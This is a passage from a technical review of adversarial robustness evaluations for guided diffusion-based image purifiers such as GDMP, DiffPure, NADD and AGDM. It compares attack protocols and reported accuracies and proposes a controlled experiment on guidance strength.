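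The attack on the contrastive purifier used half as many iterations as the others because the guidance made each iteration so slow. A full attack might have lowered the purifier's accuracy further. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) also lists slowness as a major limitation of gradient-based guidance.

Results were better under a small ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the contrastive purifier reached 86.13% on the smaller classifier and 84.37% on the larger one, compared with DiffPure's 79.45% and 82.97%. These attacks also used half the iterations of the full attack. Lee and Kim's unguided purifier scored 83.59% and 83.75% under the full attack, so the evidence that guidance helps remains weak.

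Both papers also list an AutoAttack result of 77.08% for the contrastive purifier, next to 63.60% for DiffPure. The 77.08% matches Bai and colleagues' figure for an attack without access to the purifier's gradients, while the 63.60% comes from an attack with access to them. The ImageNet comparison has a similar problem. Both papers list 41.70% for the contrastive purifier, which matches Bai and colleagues' result without purifier gradients. Under that attack, DiffPure and GDMP each scored 42.58%.

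### Dependence on the batch

With contrastive guidance, the purified version of an image depends on which other images are in the batch, whereas all the other purifiers discussed so far can process each image on its own.

A single image has no negatives, so the sum in the denominator of Bai and colleagues' InfoNCE formula is empty and the loss is undefined. The usual version counts the positive among the candidates, so the fraction equals 1 whatever the features are, and the guidance is zero. Either way, the guidance doesn't help a system that receives one photograph at a time unless the defender supplies other images for comparison.

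A batch from a single class causes a different problem. If a traffic camera recorded a long series of trucks, the contrastive loss would push each image away from the features it shares with the others, including those that identify it as a truck. The hard-negative loss would not fix this if it still assumed that only a tenth of the images share the anchor's class. Benchmarks that mix classes randomly within each batch wouldn't reveal the problem.

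An attacker may also be able to affect other people's images by submitting one of their own. If the anchor is at +4, as in the earlier example, and the attacker's image has a feature value of +20, the attacker's image would receive practically all the weight, even in a large batch, because the weights grow exponentially with the dot product. The guidance on the anchor would change from +4μ to 8μ − 20μ = −12μ, away from its true class. Scaling features to unit length would limit this, because the attacker could no longer gain weight by making features larger. The added noise and the denoising might also weaken the attack, but Bai and colleagues don't report a test of it.

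Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on test-time adaptation, in which a classifier adjusts itself to each batch it receives. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), malicious images making up 5% of a batch caused errors chosen by the attacker on other users' unaltered images, with a success rate above 92% on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) traces one route for such attacks to the mean and variance that a network computes over the whole batch. Changing one image changes these statistics, which affects how the network processes the rest. Contrastive guidance provides a more direct route, because the sum over negatives puts every image's features into the gradient for every other image.

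The defender could close this route by taking the negatives from a fixed collection of clean images. According to Croce and colleagues, Mao and colleagues' defense does this, and Ouyang and colleagues list real images as one possible source of negatives. A fixed collection would also let the purifier handle single images. But it would still contain images of the anchor's own class, which would repel the anchor. To exclude them, the defender would need a label for the anchor, and contrastive guidance is meant to work without labels.

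## What attacks that know the guidance show

Most of the robust accuracies reported for guided purifiers come from attacks that could not fully follow the purifier's gradients. Other groups have often measured much lower accuracies, with the largest drop for GDMP.

### Following gradients through a guided purifier

To attack a purifier directly, an attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. Ordinary software keeps a network's intermediate values in memory until it has computed the gradient, and a hundred calls to a diffusion model produce too many to store. The computation is also slow. If a purifier calls its network 30 times, an attack that uses 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples on 512 images needs about 61 million forward calls and as many backward ones. Lee and Kim put the time for such an experiment at almost ten days on one A100 GPU.

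Checkpointing solves the memory problem. The program stores only the image after each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time as it works backward. The gradient is exact, but the attacker has to run the purifier twice.

Randomness is a separate difficulty, because a perturbation that works for one random draw may not work for another. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that EOT's averaging can make attacks ineffective, and they instead attack selected purifications that are vulnerable. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built GDMP.)

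Guidance adds a further complication because the input affects the result by two routes. With summed squared error, GDMP's guided step is

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) − 2sΣ(x_t − x_adv^t) + noise

and its derivative with respect to the attacked image is

dx_{t−1}/dx_adv = ( ∂μ_θ/∂x_t − 2sΣ ) · dx_t/dx_adv + 2sΣ√ᾱ_t · I

The first term is the effect through the image in progress, and the second is the direct effect of the guide. An attack that treats the guide as fixed loses the second term. An attack can also lose both terms containing s, because the guidance is a gradient and standard software doesn't differentiate gradients a second time by default. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that basic checkpointing makes both errors.

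These omissions matter most for a purifier that starts from pure noise, because the gradient is zero without the direct term.

If MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise, its exact gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, even when the attack includes every term. The method's ℓ1 guidance depends on x_adv only through signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. A finite change to the input can still flip signs and alter the result, but an attacker would need to replace the sign with a smooth function to get a useful gradient.

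### Lee and Kim's protocol

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, using gradients computed directly through the whole purifier. If this needs too much memory, they recommend their surrogate over the adjoint method. The surrogate removes the same noise in fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 they used 200 PGD iterations, 20 EOT samples and a fixed set of 512 images, and averaged the results over five runs.

The surrogate works poorly if it is too short. DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps at its usual noise level, and Lee and Kim attacked it through surrogates of three lengths.

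| Denoising steps in the attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 46.84% |
| 10 | 50.12% |
| 4 | 62.93% |

Li et al. later attacked DiffPure with exact gradients and as many iterations and EOT samples as before. They measured 45.83% robust accuracy, only a point below the result with the 20-step surrogate. The defense looks 16 points more robust with a four-step surrogate than with the 20-step one.

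AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of most of these defenses. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Yoon and colleagues' purifier scored 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD with EOT. DiffPure scored almost 17 points lower under PGD with EOT than under AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the gaps were only about six points for Yoon and colleagues' purifier and two for DiffPure.

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's weakness to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. AutoAttack has a mode for randomized defenses that averages gradients over 20 draws, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* points out that Nie and colleagues sometimes found it less effective than the standard mode. This is probably because AutoAttack's main gradient attacks adjust their step size according to whether the loss is still rising, and a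 randomized defense makes the loss fluctuate even when the input stays the same. Lee and Kim also gave AutoAttack only 100 iterations, half as many as PGD, which may explain part of the gap.

AutoAttack is sometimes a stronger test than PGD with EOT. Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD scored 85.30% under PGD with EOT at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but 81.03% under AutoAttack. It is safest to run both and use the lower figure.

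### GDMP under five attacks

The table shows five published results for GDMP on CIFAR-10, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Source | Settings | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind PGD | Wang and colleagues | Four runs of 36 steps, SSIM guide | 93.5% | 90.10% |
| BPDA with EOT | Wang and colleagues | Two runs of 50 steps, 100 attack iterations | – | 79.57% |
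| BPDA with EOT | COUP paper | 20 attack iterations, step size 0.007 | 93.50% | 76.22% |
| AutoAttack | AGDM paper | Not stated | 84.85% | 71.18% |
| PGD with EOT | Lee and Kim | Four runs of 36 steps, squared-error guide, 200 attack iterations | 89.96% | 24.06% |

Wang and colleagues used different purifier settings in their two tests, so the attack alone doesn't explain the first drop, of about ten points. The 76.22% appears in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with COUP. They used BPDA because GDMP didn't support gradient computation. They don't make clear whether they measured this figure themselves, but Lee and Kim independently measured 75.59% under BPDA, so it is probably about right.

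The AutoAttack result is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues list it without saying who measured it. The standard accuracy beside it is also almost nine points below GDMP's original figure, so the test probably used a different configuration, perhaps with more noise.

The largest drop came from computing gradients through the purifier. Lee and Kim's attack replaced the 36 denoising steps in each run with six, so it needed 24 network calls instead of 144 to cover all four runs. It reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA in the same study. BPDA had therefore overstated robust accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, which is consistent with the finding in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that it works poorly against diffusion purifiers.

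Some later results labeled "GDMP" can't show how its guidance performs. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* tests GDMP with the guidance switched off, because Lee and Kim had found that version the most robust.

### Did guidance cause the loss?

Lin and colleagues compare three kinds of purifier under PGD with EOT, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the final classifier.

| Purifier | Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
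|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | Distance to the input | 93.50% | 24.06% |
| AGDM | Adversarially trained classifier | 90.42% | 64.06% |

They conclude that GDMP's guidance raised standard accuracy by 3.43 points but lowered robust accuracy by 22.78 points, because it didn't account for the effect of attacks on the guidance. This comparison isn't controlled, since DiffPure adds noise once, up to level 100, while GDMP makes four runs at level 36, and the two use different samplers. The standard accuracies also come from more than one experiment. GDMP's 93.50% matches Wang and colleagues' original figure, whereas the robust accuracies for DiffPure and GDMP match Lee and Kim's. Lee and Kim measured GDMP's standard accuracy at 89.96%, which leaves no gain over DiffPure.

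Lee and Kim also ran a better comparison, testing GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on each of its two distances, keeping the rest of the defense the same.

| Guide | Standard accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Squared-error guidance lowered GDMP's robust accuracy by 14.38 points, a little under two thirds of the 22.78-point gap between DiffPure and GDMP. The remaining 8.40 points separate DiffPure from GDMP without guidance, so they must come from other differences between the two defenses. SSIM guidance lowered robust accuracy by 31.56 points, more than twice as much as squared-error guidance. These differences are far larger than the spread between runs, which was about half a point.

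The guide that helped most on clean images also left the purifier most vulnerable to attacks that know the guidance. This fits the argument that distance guidance restores the perturbation along with the content. The problem did not show up under BPDA, where all three versions scored within two points of each other. In Wang and colleagues' blind test, both guides appeared to help slightly.

Any gain in standard accuracy from guidance also seems to come with a large loss of robust accuracy. Li et al. measured 93.50% standard and 41.21% robust accuracy for unguided DiffPure with the DDIM sampler. GDMP with SSIM had almost the same standard accuracy but only 6.88% robust accuracy. The two groups' setups differ, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 34-point gap.

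Part of the loss may also arise because guidance makes successful perturbations easier to find, without making them more common. The guide lets the attacker influence every denoising step directly, and pulling toward a fixed image reduces random drift. If this explanation is right, 38.44% overstates the unguided purifier's robustness, and guidance reduces robustness by less than the measured loss. Yuezhang and Wei's tests with fixed random draws showed that unguided purifiers have weaknesses that ordinary attacks miss.

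However, if Lee and Kim's attack left out some guidance gradients, their guided figures are too high, and a complete attack would show an even greater loss.

### More noise and a mismatched attack

Zhang and colleagues, who built DiffAP, argue that it is a mistake to conclude from Lee and Kim's results that guidance reduces robustness. They argue that guided purifiers work best with much more noise than unguided ones. Under their PGD attack with EOT, GDMP's robust accuracy rose from 47.07% at 100 noising steps to 80.27% at 1,000, well above DiffPure's.

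The advantage disappeared under their asynchronous attack, in which the attacker simulates fewer noising steps than the defense uses. GDMP fell to 45.12%, nine points below DiffPure. Since the defense hadn't changed, the 80.27% must have overstated its robustness by at least 35 points.

DiffAP held up much better, but this test has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks simulating only 50 noising steps could break even the most robust settings of the standard samplers, but they used 100 in this comparison. Their attack also used only five denoising steps, and its 54.10% result for DiffPure lies between Lee and Kim's results for four-step and ten-step surrogates. A surrogate with more denoising steps would probably have made the test harder for all the purifiers, including DiffAP.

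### Class guidance under stronger attacks

AGDM's robust accuracy of 64.06% is 17.22 points above DiffPure's, so guided methods don't always have lower robust accuracy than DiffPure. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, AGDM scored 66.41% and DiffPure 51.13%. Lin and colleagues also report results for other budgets and data, but those results don't include GDMP's robust accuracy.

| Data and budget | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier | AGDM |
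|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 79.45% | 83.59% | 85.55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 38.71% | 42.15% | 45.90% |

The ℓ2 gain over Lee and Kim's unguided purifier is small, about ten images out of 512. On ImageNet, AGDM's robust accuracy was 7.19 points higher than DiffPure's, but its standard accuracy was lower, at 68.75% against 71.48%. Guidance is supposed to protect the content of clean images, so the ImageNet robustness gain probably comes from something else, such as the adversarial training of the guide.

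Lin and colleagues followed Lee and Kim's settings but don't state whether their attack differentiated through AGDM's guidance, which would require second derivatives of the robust classifier. If it didn't, 64.06% is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower.

Results for COUP conflict mainly on CIFAR-100. Using AutoAttack, Lin and colleagues measured COUP at 1.57 points below DiffPure, while the COUP paper's own ablation found that guidance added 1.88 points. Each figure has a sampling error of about two points on 512 images, and the two results come from different purifiers, so neither shows whether COUP's guidance helps or harms.

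### DiffBreak and errors in earlier attacks

Kassis and colleagues built a toolkit, DiffBreak, to compute accurate gradients through diffusion purifiers. They identify several faults in earlier attacks besides the missing guidance gradients:

- Attacks used too few EOT samples, which made the gradients noisy. DiffBreak processes the samples in parallel and can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
- Rounding could make the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
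- The backward pass didn't always reuse the random noise from the forward pass.
- *DiffHammer*'s code implemented Lee and Kim's surrogate incorrectly.

The guidance determines whether an attack needs to reuse the forward pass's noise in the backward pass. In an unguided step, the fresh noise is added, so it drops out of the step's derivative. So does the noise in GDMP's guide when the distance is squared error. SSIM is not quadratic, and its derivatives depend on the particular noise in the guide, so an attack that draws new noise in the backward pass computes the gradient of a different run.

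Kassis and colleagues write that no previous implementation supported guidance gradients, and that this created a false sense of security about purifiers that start from pure noise. The omission is a serious problem for those defenses, but the claim is too broad. COUP's adaptive attack includes the second derivatives of the classifier's confidence, although it computes the overall gradient with the adjoint method. Zhang and colleagues also included the guidance when they attacked DiffAP.

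Kassis and colleagues show theoretically that the gradient of the classifier's loss also runs through the score network, so an accurate attack searches for inputs that make this network produce misclassified images. This contradicts defenders' frequent assumption that denoising returns images to the natural distribution and leaves the attacker only the classifier to exploit. The score network's weights stay fixed, but its output depends on an input that the attacker controls. Guidance changes that output too, so an accurate attack will also search for inputs that misdirect the guidance.

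They also criticize tests that purify each attacked image only once. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs just one failure. If a perturbation fools the system on 10% of random draws, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Kassis and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when they used corrected gradients and repeated purifications. A majority vote over several purified copies recovered some robustness against attacks with ordinary budgets.

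Another attack, which spreads smooth, low-frequency changes over many pixels, reduced robust accuracy to around zero even with voting. Kassis and colleagues contrast it with norm-bounded attacks, so the result isn't comparable with figures at 8/255. FreqPure may still be vulnerable to this kind of attack, because it copies low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked image at every step.

### NADD and when to stop guiding

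NADD (2026) provides some of the best evidence on distance guidance, because its short denoising chain allows an attacker to compute full gradients. Nguyen and colleagues use at most 38 steps, and guide the early ones toward a target

x̄ = x_adv + u

where u is a random offset whose length lies within the ring. Each guided step mixes the usual denoising update with a move toward x̄. The weight of that move decreases as the noise falls, and the guidance stops completely at a chosen noise level.

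In Nguyen and colleagues' ablation, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was close to zero when guidance continued to the end. They attribute this to the diffusion model rebuilding the perturbation. Stopping earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy. For ℓ∞ attacks, they stopped while the noise still had a standard deviation of 0.585.

This is strong evidence of a leak, because Nguyen and colleagues changed only the duration of the guidance. It also suggests that NADD's robustness comes from the unguided denoising after the guidance ends. On the usual pixel scale, a noise level of 0.585 corresponds to about step 167 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, so this unguided stretch is longer than DiffPure's entire run.

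The ring probably removes little of the perturbation, since the outer radius Nguyen and colleagues suggest, 0.5 to 0.6, is only about half the length of a typical PGD perturbation. But the random offset makes the guide less predictable. Robust accuracy rose with the radius at first and fell once the outer radius exceeded 1.0.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the complete NADD defense scored 59.52% under PGD with EOT and 71.09% under AutoAttack, with 90.22% standard accuracy. Lee and Kim's unguided purifier scored 55.82% under PGD with EOT, using eight runs per image to NADD's one. NADD's 3.70-point lead is modest and also reflects a different diffusion model and sampler. Nguyen and colleagues call for tests against attackers who tailor their perturbations to the correction step.

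### The experiment still missing

Among the guided purifiers covered here, only NADD has a reported attack through every step of the guided process. The table shows how close published tests of the others have come to such an attack.

| Guided purifier | Closest test to a full-gradient attack |
|---|---|
| GDMP | PGD with EOT through a shortened purifier |
| MimicDiffusion and DiffAP | PGD with EOT through a five-step purifier |
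| FreqPure | PGD with EOT through a shortened purifier |
| Contrastive guidance | The same, with half the usual iterations |
| AGDM | PGD with EOT, treatment of guidance gradients not stated |
| COUP | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients |
| OSCP | Diff-PGD with ten iterations, no attack aimed at the edge map |
| Language-guided purification | BPDA with EOT, no gradient through the caption |
| CoDefend | Attacks on the undefended model |

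No published test of COUP, language-guided purification or CoDefend uses gradients computed directly through the whole defense. Wu and colleagues' pure-noise purifier belongs in the same group, since the COUP paper describes it as not supporting an adaptive attack.

No published test varies only the strength of guidance under an exact attack. Lee and Kim switched guidance on and off, but they used a surrogate and compared two kinds of distance, not several strengths of one. Nguyen and colleagues varied the duration. A controlled experiment would work as follows:

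1. Fix the diffusion model, classifier, sampler, noise level, number of runs and test images.
2. Raise the guidance scale in steps from zero until the purified image nearly matches the guide.
3. At each scale, design a new attack with exact gradients through both the denoising and the guidance. Include BPDA and attacks transferred from the other scales, and keep the lowest accuracy.
4. Repeat the test without guidance at several noise levels, to find the best robust accuracy an unguided purifier can achieve at each standard accuracy.

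Unlike a simple on-off test, the last step can separate two explanations. If guidance merely acts like a lower noise level, the guided results should fall on the same curve as the unguided ones. Results below the curve would mean that guidance preserves the attack more effectively than the content. Only results above the curve would justify using guidance. Running the attacks with both fresh and fixed random draws would also show whether any advantage depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise.

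For class guidance, the attacker should also try to control which class leads at the first step, not just the final label.

The experiment would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Scaling up Lee and Kim's timing suggests that testing a 100-step purifier would take about a month on one A100 GPU for each guidance scale, not counting the extra time for checkpointing and second derivatives. Testing a 38-step purifier like NADD's would take under two weeks on the same basis.
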